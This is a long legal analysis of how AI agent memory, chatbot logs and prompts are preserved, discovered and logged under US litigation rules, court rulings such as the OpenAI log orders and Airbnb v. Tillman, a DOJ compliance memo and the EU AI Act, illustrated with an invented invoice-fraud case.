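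Whether the company must keep a record of changes made after the hold depends on the dispute. This one concerns a single finished payment, so the company could copy everything relevant once and let the working store change. If a customer complained that an agent was still quoting discriminatory prices, each later change to the agent's notes could be evidence, and the company would need to keep them all. The committee's notes support this kind of proportionality, though no court has applied them to agent memory.

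A court may not accept a company's argument that its data changes too fast to capture. In *In re Concho Resources*, a securities case that Sidley also summarises, an oil company had produced millions of spreadsheet pages from a database but resisted handing over the database itself, partly because it changed constantly. The judge ordered production in the original format because the spreadsheets had lost the links between datasets and the ability to run calculations. The ruling concerned production, not preservation, but it suggests that a preserved copy of an agent's notes should include their dates, versions and originating sessions. An export of the text alone may lose what makes the notes useful as evidence.

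### The OpenAI preservation order

The largest court fight over preserving AI conversations began with a copyright claim. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 over the use of its articles to build their AI systems, and other news organizations followed (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). The publishers wanted ChatGPT's stored conversations with users, known as output logs, to see how often it reproduced their work.

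The publishers told the court about OpenAI's deletion of these logs in January 2025. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to preserve everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the conversations that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected to a "preserve everything" request, citing users' wishes and privacy laws around the world.

On May 13, 2025, Wang (2025) changed course in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* and directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" until further notice. The order applied even where a user had requested deletion or a privacy law might require it. She noted that OpenAI still had not said whether it had taken, or would take, steps to do this without a court order, and that the publishers' latest letter suggested a significant volume of deleted conversations.

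OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) sets out who was affected:

| Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team | ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu |
| The developer interface (API) without zero data retention | API endpoints with zero data retention |

Neither the order nor OpenAI's statement mentions ChatGPT's saved memories, which are closer to an agent's working memory store than the chats are.

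OpenAI argued that the order forced it to break a promise to users, since it normally removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. It called the demand speculative and said it was storing the data separately, where only a small legal and security team could access it. When asked whether the order violated European privacy law, OpenAI replied only that it had to follow the law and that the demand did not meet its privacy standards. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the request "sets a bad precedent", according to Claims Journal (2025).

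Within days, Judge Wang declined to reconsider the order. *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (Maatman, Donoho and Ryan) explains that it was too early to decide whether the burden was proportionate. On June 26 the district judge, Sidney Stein, also upheld the order. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he called it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. If so, the chats that OpenAI kept would understate the infringement.

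That inference is plausible but weak, since people delete chats for many reasons and most of the people affected had nothing to do with the case. The better argument for the order is that the court could later release stored data but could not recover deleted data. However, this argument could justify preserving almost anything. OpenAI might have received a narrower order if it had answered the January question with a workable way to separate the data. Maatman and colleagues likewise advise companies to build controls for pausing deletion by user, region or product before a court asks for them.

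The obligation ended by agreement. Under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), approved on October 9, OpenAI could resume deletion as of September 26, with three qualifications:

- OpenAI had to keep what it had already set aside, except data from requests originating in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.
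- It had to go on preserving output logs from accounts linked to nearly 90 listed web domains, wherever the requests came from.
- The agreement did not alter either side's duties under Rule 37(e).

OpenAI later described the data it still held as limited user data from April to September 2025. The data probably starts in April because OpenAI had a 30-day deletion period, so chats that users deleted in mid-April would still have been on its systems when the order arrived.

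The parties still dispute what OpenAI lost. In a sanctions motion of July 9, 2026, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations or compressed them so that nobody could search them, and that it kept deleting conversations after the May 2025 order. They also allege that this skewed the sample of 20 million logs OpenAI produced. They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample, to find that ChatGPT's logs contain "substantial and systematic" copying of their work, and to tell the jury about that finding. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false", according to World IP Review's *NYT accuses OpenAI of lying and destroying evidence*.

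Excluding the sample is the only remedy for which the publishers' motion relies on prejudice alone under Rule 37(e). For the finding about copying, they must show intent unless the court accepts one of their other grounds, such as disobedience of its orders. Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2026), a site that follows AI copyright suits, reported that Judge Wang asked for a briefing schedule by July 17. There appears to have been no ruling as of early December.

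### Would deleting the note on Day 25 be spoliation?

What must be preserved depends first on what the invented company's staff know. If they have noticed only a wrong account number, a lawsuit may not yet be foreseeable. If they know that $48,000 went to a stranger and that the real supplier remains unpaid, they should expect a dispute, and the duty to preserve has very probably begun, even if the supplier does not complain until Day 60.

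Deleting the file alone would not lose the information, because copies would remain for a time in the version history and the event stream, and perhaps in the inbox. If a court could get the same facts from those copies, it should take no measures under Rule 37(e). The information could be lost if staff deleted the whole store, the session transcripts and the email. Doing nothing is also risky, because the Day 1 version may reach its 30-day limit about six days later, and Anthropic may then delete it if the agent has since revised the note.

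If every copy disappeared, the supplier could argue prejudice, because the note and the session records might show that the company's agent accepted new bank details without checking them. The loss could also hurt the company, since the same records would help its defence if the false email came from the supplier's own hacked account. Whether a court found intent would depend largely on the circumstances. An employee could innocently explain deleting the note to stop another bad payment, but would struggle to explain purging the transcripts after reading the supplier's first angry letter.

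The supplier might not be able to use the federal courts. An ordinary contract claim there usually needs more than $75,000 at stake, so a suit over $48,000 would probably go to a New York state court. K&L Gates notes that most states also require parties to preserve relevant information once they reasonably anticipate litigation, but New York's courts are not bound by the federal requirement of intent.

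Staff can meet the duty and still stop the agent from using the false details. A defensible first hour might go like this:

1. **Stop the agent.** Suspend its payments to this supplier, remove its permission to write to the store, and cancel any scheduled consolidation.
2. **Copy before changing anything.** Export the note, all its versions, the sessions from Day 1 and Day 20, the event stream and the original email. Record the model version, standing instructions and permissions.
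3. **Suspend deletion.** Turn off automatic deletion for the relevant mailboxes and logs, and ask the vendor about any period that the company cannot change itself.
4. **Quarantine the note.** Quarantine means keeping an entry for inspection while preventing the agent from reading it. Once someone has checked the copy, staff can delete the live file, along with any summary that repeats the false details, after copying that too.
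5. **Call a lawyer and write down what happened.** The record should list who copied or deleted what, and when. PharmacyChecker's employee made his choices alone, and the judge criticised the company for it.

The company does not have to preserve every note its agent has written. K&L Gates warns that overly broad retention creates burden and risk, and notes about unrelated suppliers have no obvious bearing on this payment. But until a lawyer lifts the hold, staff should not redact the last copy of the false note without first checking how the GDPR treats data needed for a lawsuit. This applies even after the employee in Madrid asks for erasure on Day 40.

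## Who can obtain agent memory, and what protects it?

A legal hold requires the holder to preserve a note, but not to give the other side a copy. To get one, a party to a US civil suit requests it in discovery, and the holder can refuse only on certain grounds. The rulings so far mostly concern people typing questions into chatbots, and it's debatable how far those rulings apply to notes an agent wrote for itself.

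### What a party can ask for

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(b)(1) lets a party obtain discovery of any matter that is not privileged, relevant to a party's claim or defence, and proportional to the needs of the case. Courts judge proportionality by the importance of the issues, the money in dispute, each side's resources and access to the information, how much the material would help resolve the issues, and whether the burden of producing it outweighs the likely benefit. The material need not be admissible at trial, so a party may obtain a memory entry even if its reliability is doubtful.

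Under Rule 34, the other party must also have the material in its "possession, custody, or control". Control matters for agent memory because much of it sits on vendors' servers. Some federal courts define control as the legal right to obtain the material, while others, including those in New York, define it as the practical ability to get it. The invented company controls its hosted notes under either definition, because its staff can open and export them through the company's own account.

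Other cases are less clear. A ChatGPT user can hand over the list of saved memories but sees only a summary of what the system derived from past chats, so a lawyer would probably have to seek the rest from OpenAI. A customer may have no control over copies that a provider keeps for its own safety checks. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) points out that an employer may not know what its staff typed into consumer accounts.

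### The order to produce 20 million ChatGPT logs

In May 2024, the news publishers suing OpenAI over copyright asked for ChatGPT logs related to their content. OpenAI holds tens of billions of conversations and compresses them for storage, so nobody can search them without decompressing them. The two sides therefore negotiated over a sample. The publishers proposed 1.4 billion conversations, later asked the court for 120 million, and then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million, from which OpenAI would remove names and other identifying details.

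In October 2025, OpenAI and the publishers disagreed over how much of the sample OpenAI had to hand over. OpenAI offered to search it and produce only the conversations that touched the publishers' works. The publishers wanted all of it and accused OpenAI of going back on an agreement. OpenAI replied that the parties had never agreed on this point. In November, Magistrate Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the entire sample, and in early December the judge declined to reconsider.

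OpenAI (2025) then asked the district judge to set the orders aside. It argued that the users had no part in the case and no chance to object. Removing names, contact details and identifying numbers would still leave medical details, confidential source code or a discussion of someone's immigration status. De-identification can also fail. After AOL released the anonymised searches of 650,000 people in 2006, two New York Times reporters identified one of them.

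OpenAI also argued that full production was unnecessary. The publishers estimated that 0.001 to 0.006 percent of conversations would bear on their works, or 200 to 1,200 in this sample. OpenAI proposed to find those with search terms and text matching. For the rest, it would use classifiers, which sort conversations by type, so that the publishers could study how people use ChatGPT without reading the conversations.

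Wang had already found the other conversations relevant. Even chats that copy nothing bear on OpenAI's fair use defence, which depends partly on how people ordinarily use ChatGPT. She called the users' privacy interests "sincere" but found three safeguards sufficient: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the de-identification, and a protective order limiting what the parties may do with confidential material.

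The district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld Wang's orders on January 5, 2026. OpenAI had relied on *SEC v. Rajaratnam*, a 2010 appeal in which the court refused to allow disclosure of thousands of wiretapped conversations without limiting it to relevant material. Stein distinguished the case because ChatGPT's users had given OpenAI their words voluntarily and nobody disputed that OpenAI kept them lawfully. He also found no authority that required Wang to choose the least burdensome method, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider. His review was deferential, so he did not have to decide whether he would have made the same rulings. He held that they were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", as quoted in ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

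The orders are more convincing on relevance than on privacy. If OpenAI wants to rely on ordinary use, the publishers should be able to check its account against the conversations as well as OpenAI's labels. But de-identification leaves the content of those conversations readable. The publishers can still read a stranger's business plan, and only the protective order stops them from disclosing it.

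Wang had earlier refused to make the New York Times produce its staff's AI logs. Susskind (2026), in *Discoverability of AI Data*, explains that the Times would have had to review more than 80,000 entries. The court estimated that this would take over 1,300 hours and cost more than $1 million for the privilege review alone. Wang held that the logs were not relevant to the central issue and that producing them would have been disproportionate anyway. OpenAI complained that the court had protected a party's private material and exposed that of bystanders. The difference in relevance answers only part of this complaint, because the Times had lawyers to assert its privileges and the ChatGPT users did not.

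In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). These logs predate the filter OpenAI introduced to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles.

### Warrants, subpoenas and reports to the police

Investigators often get chat histories without asking the AI company. *United States v. Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026) describes how FBI agents with a warrant searched the home of Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with defrauding investors. They seized papers and devices, which included about 31 documents recording his conversations with Claude. A similar search of a company's computers could turn up an agent's memory files if the company kept them on its own disks.

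In August 2026, the Washington Post counted 12 public court cases over the previous two years that cited chatbot conversations. The figure is a minimum because much of the evidence investigators and litigants collect never becomes public. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) retells two of the cases. In one, a teenager sued four social media companies over harm to his mental health, and defence lawyers obtained a chat in which he asked ChatGPT about his father's talk of a million-dollar settlement. In the other, OpenAI contacted the FBI about a Florida man who had repeatedly described plans to harm an ex-girlfriend. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation.

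OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts to governments and police in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier. That is still a tiny share of its hundreds of millions of users.

A civil litigant can subpoena a model provider that is not a party to the suit, but the provider is seldom the best place to start. Rule 26 requires courts to limit discovery that a party can get from a more convenient or less expensive source, usually the customer. The Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy statute, may also prevent a provider from releasing the content of customers' communications in response to a civil subpoena.

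### Two rulings on the same day

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. The work product doctrine protects material prepared because of an expected lawsuit. On February 10, 2026, two federal judges considered whether either protection covers a person's exchanges with a chatbot and reached opposite results.

After learning that he was the target of a criminal investigation, Heppner used Claude to write reports outlining his possible defence. He later gave them to his lawyers, who had not asked for them. Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could read the reports. He found that they were not privileged, because Claude is not a lawyer and the exchanges were not confidential. Anthropic's privacy policy at the time allowed it to train on them and disclose them to third parties. Rakoff also found that Heppner had not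 used Claude to get legal advice from it, though he thought this was a closer question. Giving the reports to the lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged. They were not work product either, because no lawyer had directed Heppner to prepare them and they did not reflect his lawyers' strategy.

In *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026), Sohyon Warner was suing a company and representing herself, and the defendants demanded everything about her use of AI in the case. Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan refused the demand. He held that her AI material was protected as work product and that she had not waived the protection by using ChatGPT. A party waives it only by disclosing the material to an adversary, or in a way likely to reach one, and he reasoned that AI programs "are tools, not persons".

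Rakoff denied work product protection because no lawyer was involved, so the remark about tools does not explain the difference. He relied on Claude's status as a third party only when he rejected attorney-client privilege, which disclosure to almost any outsider can destroy. Civil Rule 26(b)(3) protects material prepared by a "party or its representative", and Warner was both. Rakoff was deciding a criminal case, in which the government had seized the documents rather than requested them in discovery. He followed appeal decisions that describe the doctrine's purpose as protecting lawyers' thinking, and he expressly disagreed with *Shih v. Petal Card*, a civil ruling from his own district that did not require a lawyer's direction.

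Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco* presents the two decisions as ordinary applications of existing doctrine. That is mostly right, although the dispute over whether a client can create work product alone is real and predates chatbots. In a civil case, the text of the rule favours Patti's answer, but his ruling is not a strong precedent because he also found the demand late, irrelevant and disproportionate. Rakoff's point about confidentiality would be weaker for a business account whose contract forbids training and disclosure. He also accepted that Claude might arguably have counted as a lawyer's agent if a lawyer had told Heppner to use it.

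In *Morgan v. V2X*, a Colorado employment case decided on March 30, Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell agreed with Patti on work product. The plaintiff again had no lawyer. She asked whether everyone with a Gmail account had forfeited all confidentiality, and answered that routing information through a third party's system does not do that. But she made the plaintiff name the AI tool he had used. Smith's (2026) *Morgan v. V2X, Inc. Decision Sets Precedent on AI Disclosure in Discovery* attributes this to the defendant's right to know where its confidential information might have gone. The plaintiff had not shown that the tool's name would reveal his strategy.

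### An expert's prompts

Experts who testify get less protection. The Conservation Law Foundation is suing the operator of a New Haven fuel terminal over pollution, and the foundation's expert is the Harvard historian Naomi Oreskes. Her research assistant used OpenAI's GPT-4o to filter documents for her to review. She testified that she had used AI "as a sieve" to find those that could be relevant to a particular question.

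The opposing party sought the AI prompts an expert had used in her work. A magistrate judge ordered their disclosure in May 2026 because they were part of the expert's method, and District Judge Vernon Oliver affirmed the order in November. According to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026), Oliver added as a separate ground that an expert's report must disclose the basis for her opinions, including prompts used to select the documents she reads.

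The foundation has until December 18 to comply, but nobody kept a complete record of the prompts. In August 2025, it told the defendants that no experimental prompts were stored. The parties' 2024 agreement on expert materials did not mention AI, so the foundation's team had no warning from it to save the prompts.

### Airbnb v. Tillman

Material that a party hands over in discovery is often covered by a protective order, and an agent can violate that order even if nobody sends it a file. Airbnb is suing Alan Tillman, who represents himself, in a trademark case in Kansas. In *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*, Robinson (2026) traces the protective-order dispute in that case to an optional clause that the federal court in Kansas added to its model protective order in December 2025. Under that clause, a party that submitted confidential information to an AI tool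 had to "ensure" certain safeguards.

The parties adopted a stricter version. Anyone who "intends to submit" such material must "first certify in writing" to the other side that they can delete it from the tool when the case ends, that unauthorised people cannot access it, and that the environment is secure. Airbnb then produced material including marketing data, settlement agreements and an expert's report. In April 2026 it reminded Tillman of the procedure for "uploading" its documents to an AI tool, and he promised to comply.

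At his deposition in July, Tillman said that "nothing has been uploaded". The files were on his own hard drive, but he had allowed Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to open the folder when it worked on the case. He acknowledged that AI had examined the expert's report. His defence rested on the difference between uploading a file and letting a program read it where it is. That difference is technically smaller than it sounds, because a model on a provider's servers can read a local file only if the software sends it the text.

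Magistrate Judge Jennifer Wieland told Tillman in September that she could not, "under any read of the English language", accept that giving Codex access to the documents was not submitting them. She ruled against him on December 2. Tillman had asked her to rewrite the clause to cover a program's "intentional selection, retrieval, indexing, or review" of local files. She found the change unnecessary and noted that his conduct would have met his own definition.

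Tillman could not have given the full certification. He said he could erase his folder and the outputs on his machine, but could not vouch for what the provider's retention and backup systems did with the data. His account was at ChatGPT's Business level or higher, so the problem is not limited to free accounts.

Wieland permanently barred him from using any AI-enabled program on Airbnb's confidential material. He must move the files to where his AI tools cannot access them, with deadlines between December 9 and December 31, and pay Airbnb's reasonable expenses for briefing the sanctions motion. She refused to ban AI from the whole case or to strike the filings he wrote with its help. Either side may still object to the district judge.

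Her reasoning suggests that access alone is enough, but that question did not arise because Codex had read at least one report. An agent with permission to open a folder may never open a particular file. Its user could then argue that no submission took place, but would need an activity log to prove it.

The Colorado order in *Morgan* addresses the same risk through the provider's contract. A party may put confidential information into an AI tool only if the contract bars the provider from storing or using inputs to train its model, and from disclosing them except where the service requires it. Smith reports that the order also requires deletion rights. The Colorado clause is easier to obey because a user can check a contract but can't inspect a provider's backups. However, it gives the other side only a promise of deletion, not proof. Akin Gump's *Federal Courts Issue Diverging Rulings on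 the Use of Generative AI* describes a stricter order from another court, which banned public AI tools for all discovery material, confidential or not, and required closed enterprise systems.

An agent that has read a confidential report may have saved notes on it, and those notes stay in its memory when the report is moved to another folder. A careful protective order would explicitly cover such notes.

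### Notes that nobody asked for

Most of the reasoning that protected Warner does not apply to an ordinary agent note. She was preparing a lawsuit, whereas the purchasing agent saved the supplier's bank details to pay bills, so its note fails the work product test under either Patti's or Rakoff's approach. The note is also not a communication with a lawyer. Patti's description of AI programs as tools even helps the party seeking the note, because notes that a company's tool makes in the course of business are the company's own documents. In *Morgan*, Braswell wanted to protect the strategy that people reveal when they work through a case with a chatbot, but a note containing an account number reveals no strategy.

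An agent that works for a lawyer is a harder case. Suppose the company's lawyer asks an agent to assess the supplier's claim, and the agent, unprompted, saves a note that the company is probably liable. Rakoff's comment about a lawyer's agent ought to cover the note, because the agent made it during a task the lawyer ordered, even though the lawyer didn't ask for the note itself. No court in these cases has decided the point. If the agent saves the note in a store that purchasing staff and their agents also read from, the company will struggle to call the note confidential, and someone will have to separate the legal entries from the rest by hand. A separate store for legal work avoids both problems.

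Oliver's reasoning applies more easily to agent memory. An agent includes saved notes in its later requests to the model, where they can steer a search just as a typed prompt does. If an expert's agent saved a note that marketing emails are never relevant, and skipped them from then on, the note would help determine what the expert read. The other side would have a good argument that the note was part of the basis for her opinions, even though nobody on her team wrote it.

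### Day 60

The supplier sues, probably in a New York state court, and its lawyers send discovery requests. New York's courts ask whether information is "material and necessary" to the claim or defence. The federal rulings would be persuasive there but not binding.

| What the supplier requests | The company's best objection | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The false note, its versions, the Day 1 and Day 20 sessions, and the email | None of substance | The company produces them |
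| Every note in the store | Notes about other suppliers are irrelevant | The court probably narrows the request |
| Notes from an inquiry that a lawyer ordered after Day 25 | Work product | The notes are probably safe, but the facts in them are not |
| An employee's question to a consumer chatbot on Day 26 about whether the company is to blame | Work product | Uncertain, because *Heppner* and *Warner* point in different directions |

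The company's own defence could weaken its objection to the second request. If it claims that its agent normally checks new bank details before paying, the supplier can fairly ask to see how the agent handled other suppliers. OpenAI similarly made millions of unrelated conversations relevant by relying on ordinary use in its defence.

Sending the Day 1 note to the company's lawyer will not protect it, just as Heppner's reports did not become protected when his lawyers received them. The company can ask for a protective order to cover account numbers and the name of the employee in Madrid. Once the supplier's lawyers have the files, they should check which of their own AI agents can open them.

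The company can also request the supplier's mail records to find out whether an intruder sent the false details from the supplier's own account. If the supplier uses an agent for its email, the company can request that agent's memory too.

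## What do prosecutors, regulators and auditors expect to reconstruct?

Investigators usually want to reconstruct who told an agent to do what and what the agent then did, whereas discovery gives a litigant whatever documents exist. On December 3, 2026, US Attorney General Todd Blanche directed federal prosecutors to consider whether a company's records allow such a reconstruction. The EU's AI Act will require some companies to keep logs for a similar purpose, but not until December 2027 at the earliest.

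### The Justice Department memorandum

In a nine-page memorandum, Blanche tells prosecutors how to assess a company's compliance program, the policies, staff and controls it uses to try to prevent and detect crime in its own business. The Department of Justice (2026) announced the memorandum as guidance on companies that develop, deploy or use "Super Intelligence". The US government now uses this term for AI, a change President Trump ordered on September 29, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

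A footnote in the memo ties the name to the existing statutory definition of AI, which Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, reads as broad enough to cover many ordinary business tools. The purchasing agent would almost certainly be covered, even though the name suggests something far more advanced than software that pays invoices.

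Under one of the memo's six principles, prosecutors should ask whether records "permit a reliable account" of the human instructions, decisions, warnings and actions surrounding the AI, and of what the system did.

Agent memory helps little in reconstructing what people did and knew. The supplier note doesn't show who allowed the agent to pay invoices, or whether anyone objected. Suppose an accountant had emailed a manager on Day 10 to warn that the agent accepted new bank details without checking them. A prosecutor might care more about that email than about the note, because most crimes depend on what people knew or intended. The memo does not change the elements of any offence. Unexpected behaviour by an AI system does not by itself make a company criminally liable, and handing a task to AI does not protect anyone who knowingly took part in a crime.

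The fictional company was the victim of a fraud, so prosecutors would usually want its records as evidence against the fraudster. They would ask the memo's questions about the company's own controls only if they suspected the company, for instance because the $48,000 looked like a disguised bribe.

### Rebuilding what the agent did

One of the memo's illustrative questions for prosecutors is whether independent personnel can reconstruct an agent's actions across different systems and third parties. Robinson gives the example of an agent that changes the price in a supplier contract, emails the supplier and books the order overnight, without any employee input. Evidence of those three actions could easily be in three different systems.

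The Day 20 payment has the same problem. The session record on Anthropic's service shows that the agent opened the note and called a payment tool. The accounting software shows an invoice marked as paid, and the bank's records show which account received the money. These records may have no identifier in common. If the agent paid 30 invoices in one session, an investigator might have to match the records by amount and time. The company could avoid this by attaching the session's identifier to every payment request, which is easy to set up but has to be done before the payments are made.

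"Independent personnel" probably means people who neither built nor supervised the agent. They would not know which instructions and permissions were in force on Day 20, and the settings might have changed since. The company therefore needs dated copies of the settings as well as a log of the agent's actions.

Prosecutors may also ask whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation begins. A company that already knows how to suspend deletion for a lawsuit can use the same controls.

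The memo tells prosecutors to examine what the company delegated, who was responsible for oversight, and whether the controls were a reasonable response to the risks. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the memo's warning that permissions and instructions to "follow the law" do not by themselves establish effectiveness. A company therefore needs to show more than that its purchasing agent had permission to pay. A better control would require an employee to telephone a supplier before the agent pays into a changed account. The company would also need a record that employees made the calls.

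### When is zero data retention reasonable?

According to the memo, prosecutors should ask whether choices such as zero data retention were reasonable given the risks of the use. Robinson says they should also ask whether the company kept other evidence.

That last question will probably decide most cases. A company can use zero data retention and still record every prompt, reply and tool call on its own servers. Investigators couldn't check those records against the provider's, but they would still have an account of what happened. Keeping neither set of records could be reasonable for a team that uses a chatbot to polish marketing copy, but it would be hard to defend for an agent that pays invoices.

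Companies have good reasons to choose zero data retention, including privacy law, promises to clients and pressure from courts. Tillman, the litigant in the Airbnb case, got into trouble with the court partly because he could not vouch for what his AI provider retained. Robinson suggests watching how choices made to comply with privacy laws are treated. A company can address the concern about the provider's copy by keeping the log on its own systems, but it then holds the personal data itself and must justify doing so.

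When a company turned on zero data retention also matters. A company that has used it since first deploying an agent can point to its original reasons, but one that turns it on after learning of an investigation, and keeps no other records, invites the inference that it wanted to hide something.

### No new duty, but a reason to keep records

The memo "creates no new legal obligations" and does not require any particular recordkeeping procedure, so a company does not break the law merely by failing to keep the records it describes. Smalley reports that the department also says it will not act as a "general regulator" of AI.

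Missing or poor records could still count against a company that had no separate duty to keep them, though only if prosecutors were already considering a case. The memo supplements two existing documents, a section of the Justice Manual on prosecuting companies and the Criminal Division's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*. Prosecutors already use these to decide whether to charge a company, how large a penalty to seek and whether to demand continued supervision.

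Under the guidance, prosecutors may also credit a program that gave AI risks appropriate attention, even if it failed to prevent the misconduct. Early detection followed by self-reporting counts strongly in the company's favour, and a log that let staff find the false payment on Day 25 would be useful evidence of early detection. Under most statutes, weak controls do not establish criminal intent. The memo notes exceptions such as the Bank Secrecy Act, under which a financial institution can commit an offence by failing to maintain a proper anti-money-laundering program.

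The memo's main weakness is that it gives companies little guidance on how much record-keeping is enough. It sets no retention period, and prosecutors will judge whether a company's practices were reasonable only after something has gone wrong. The general limitation period for federal crimes is five years, so an investigation could begin long after a company deleted its logs under an ordinary 90-day policy. A fixed rule would be easier to follow, but it would impose the same requirements on a chatbot that suggests headlines and an agent that moves money.

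The Justice Department prepared the memo with its Super Intelligence Task Force, which can revise it, so companies may get more detail later. Dille (2026) describes the task force as coordinating the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*.

### The EU's logging duties

The AI Act, unlike the memo, imposes a legal duty to keep logs, but only for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. It divides that duty between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its professional activities.

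| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider, when designing the system | Build in automatic recording of events over the system's lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatically generated logs that are under its control |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the automatically generated logs that are under its control |

Both must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months. A company whose hiring agent rejects an applicant may well need the logs for longer, depending on how long that applicant has to bring a discrimination claim.

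The minimum applies unless EU or national law provides otherwise, "in particular" EU law on the protection of personal data, according to the text of Article 19 reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu. Such a law could set a longer or shorter period. But the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not specify a number of months for AI logs, and its right to erasure has an exception for data that a company must process to meet a legal obligation. A company therefore cannot determine from either text exactly when it must delete a log entry about a person. Under a special rule, financial institutions keep the logs as part of the documentation that EU financial services law already requires.

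None of these duties applies yet. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the July 2026 amendment of the Act, gives the new dates:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Products, or safety components of products, under the laws in Annex I | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made the change and gives as one reason the late preparation of technical standards that are supposed to show providers how to comply. Companies designing an agent now therefore know when the duty begins but have little official detail on what a sufficient log looks like.

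#### Which agents are high-risk?

The Act has no separate category for agents. Classification depends on the purpose for which a company intends to use the system. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the uses in Annex III. An agent that screens job applications or assesses whether a person can repay a loan is normally high-risk. Systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task can be exempt, unless they profile people.

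An agent that orders printer paper and pays suppliers is not on the list, even though it can lose a lot of money. The invented company therefore has no logging duty under these articles. This would change if the company also used the agent to rate its purchasing staff's performance, because evaluating workers is a listed use.

Such a change of use could also make the company a provider under the Act, which applies when a company gives a high-risk purpose to a general-purpose system that was not high-risk. A manager who adds "rank these applicants" to an agent's instructions could therefore give the company far more duties than keeping a log. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on classification, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, and these should help with borderline cases.

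#### Events or memory?

The European Commission's *Article 12* describes logs as the "automatic recording of events". A working memory store is not a log in this sense, and nothing in Articles 12, 19 or 26(6) forbids the agent from overwriting a note or requires the company to keep the whole store for six months.

But writing, reading and deleting a note are events, and some of them belong in the log. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* reproduces the requirement that the log cover events relevant to identifying when the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to monitoring the system's operation.

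A hiring agent might save a note that applicants with employment gaps tend to leave within a year, then rank such applicants lower for months. This could disadvantage people who took time off to raise children. The moments when the agent wrote and opened the note are clearly relevant to identifying the risk, but a log entry recording only that it opened a file called "hiring notes" would not reveal the problem. The log should include the note's text or point to a saved version that lasts as long as the log. Anthropic's 30-day version history would be too short for the second option.

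This is an inference from the purposes in Article 12, and a company could argue for less. aai-institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record. The Act does set minimum contents for records of remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, including the time of each use and the input that produced a match. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's internal documentation, wrongly presents a similar list as the minimum for every high-risk system.

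An agent's own notes on its work would be a poor substitute for the log, because if the agent chooses what to write down, the record depends on the judgement of the system it is supposed to monitor. FireTail's *Article 12 and the Logging Mandate* (2026) argues that "automatic" means recording each event as it happens, without an operator's intervention, so neither manual captures nor scheduled exports qualify. FireTail sells AI security products and has an interest in a strict reading, but the text of Article 12 supports its main point.

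Zero data retention does not remove the duty to log events. If a company builds a hiring agent on a model whose provider stores nothing, the company must record the events in its own software, because Article 12 applies to the agent as a whole. The company must still build a system that produces logs, even though the words "under its control" excuse it from keeping logs that only somebody else holds.

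Article 73 of the Act could also apply directly to the memory store. It requires providers of high-risk systems to investigate serious incidents and, until they have told the authorities, bars them from altering the system in a way that may affect later evaluation of the causes. If the harmful note is part of the system, deleting it could be such an alteration. The provider would do better to quarantine the note and report what it plans to do.

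### What auditors check

Companies often ask for a certificate when a law does not yet apply, or applies only to part of their business. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for managing AI. Under one of its controls, an organisation decides at which stages of a system's life to record event logs, and records them at least while the system is in use. The standard sets no general retention period, and an organisation can exclude a control if it justifies the exclusion.

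An auditor who certifies a company under ISO/IEC 42001 examines how the company manages AI. The auditor might sample some logs, but the certificate does not show that anyone has tried to reconstruct a particular agent's payment. A buyer who wants that assurance can ask the vendor to pick a past transaction and explain it from the records. ISO and IEC have also been developing ISO/IEC 24970, a standard for AI system logging.

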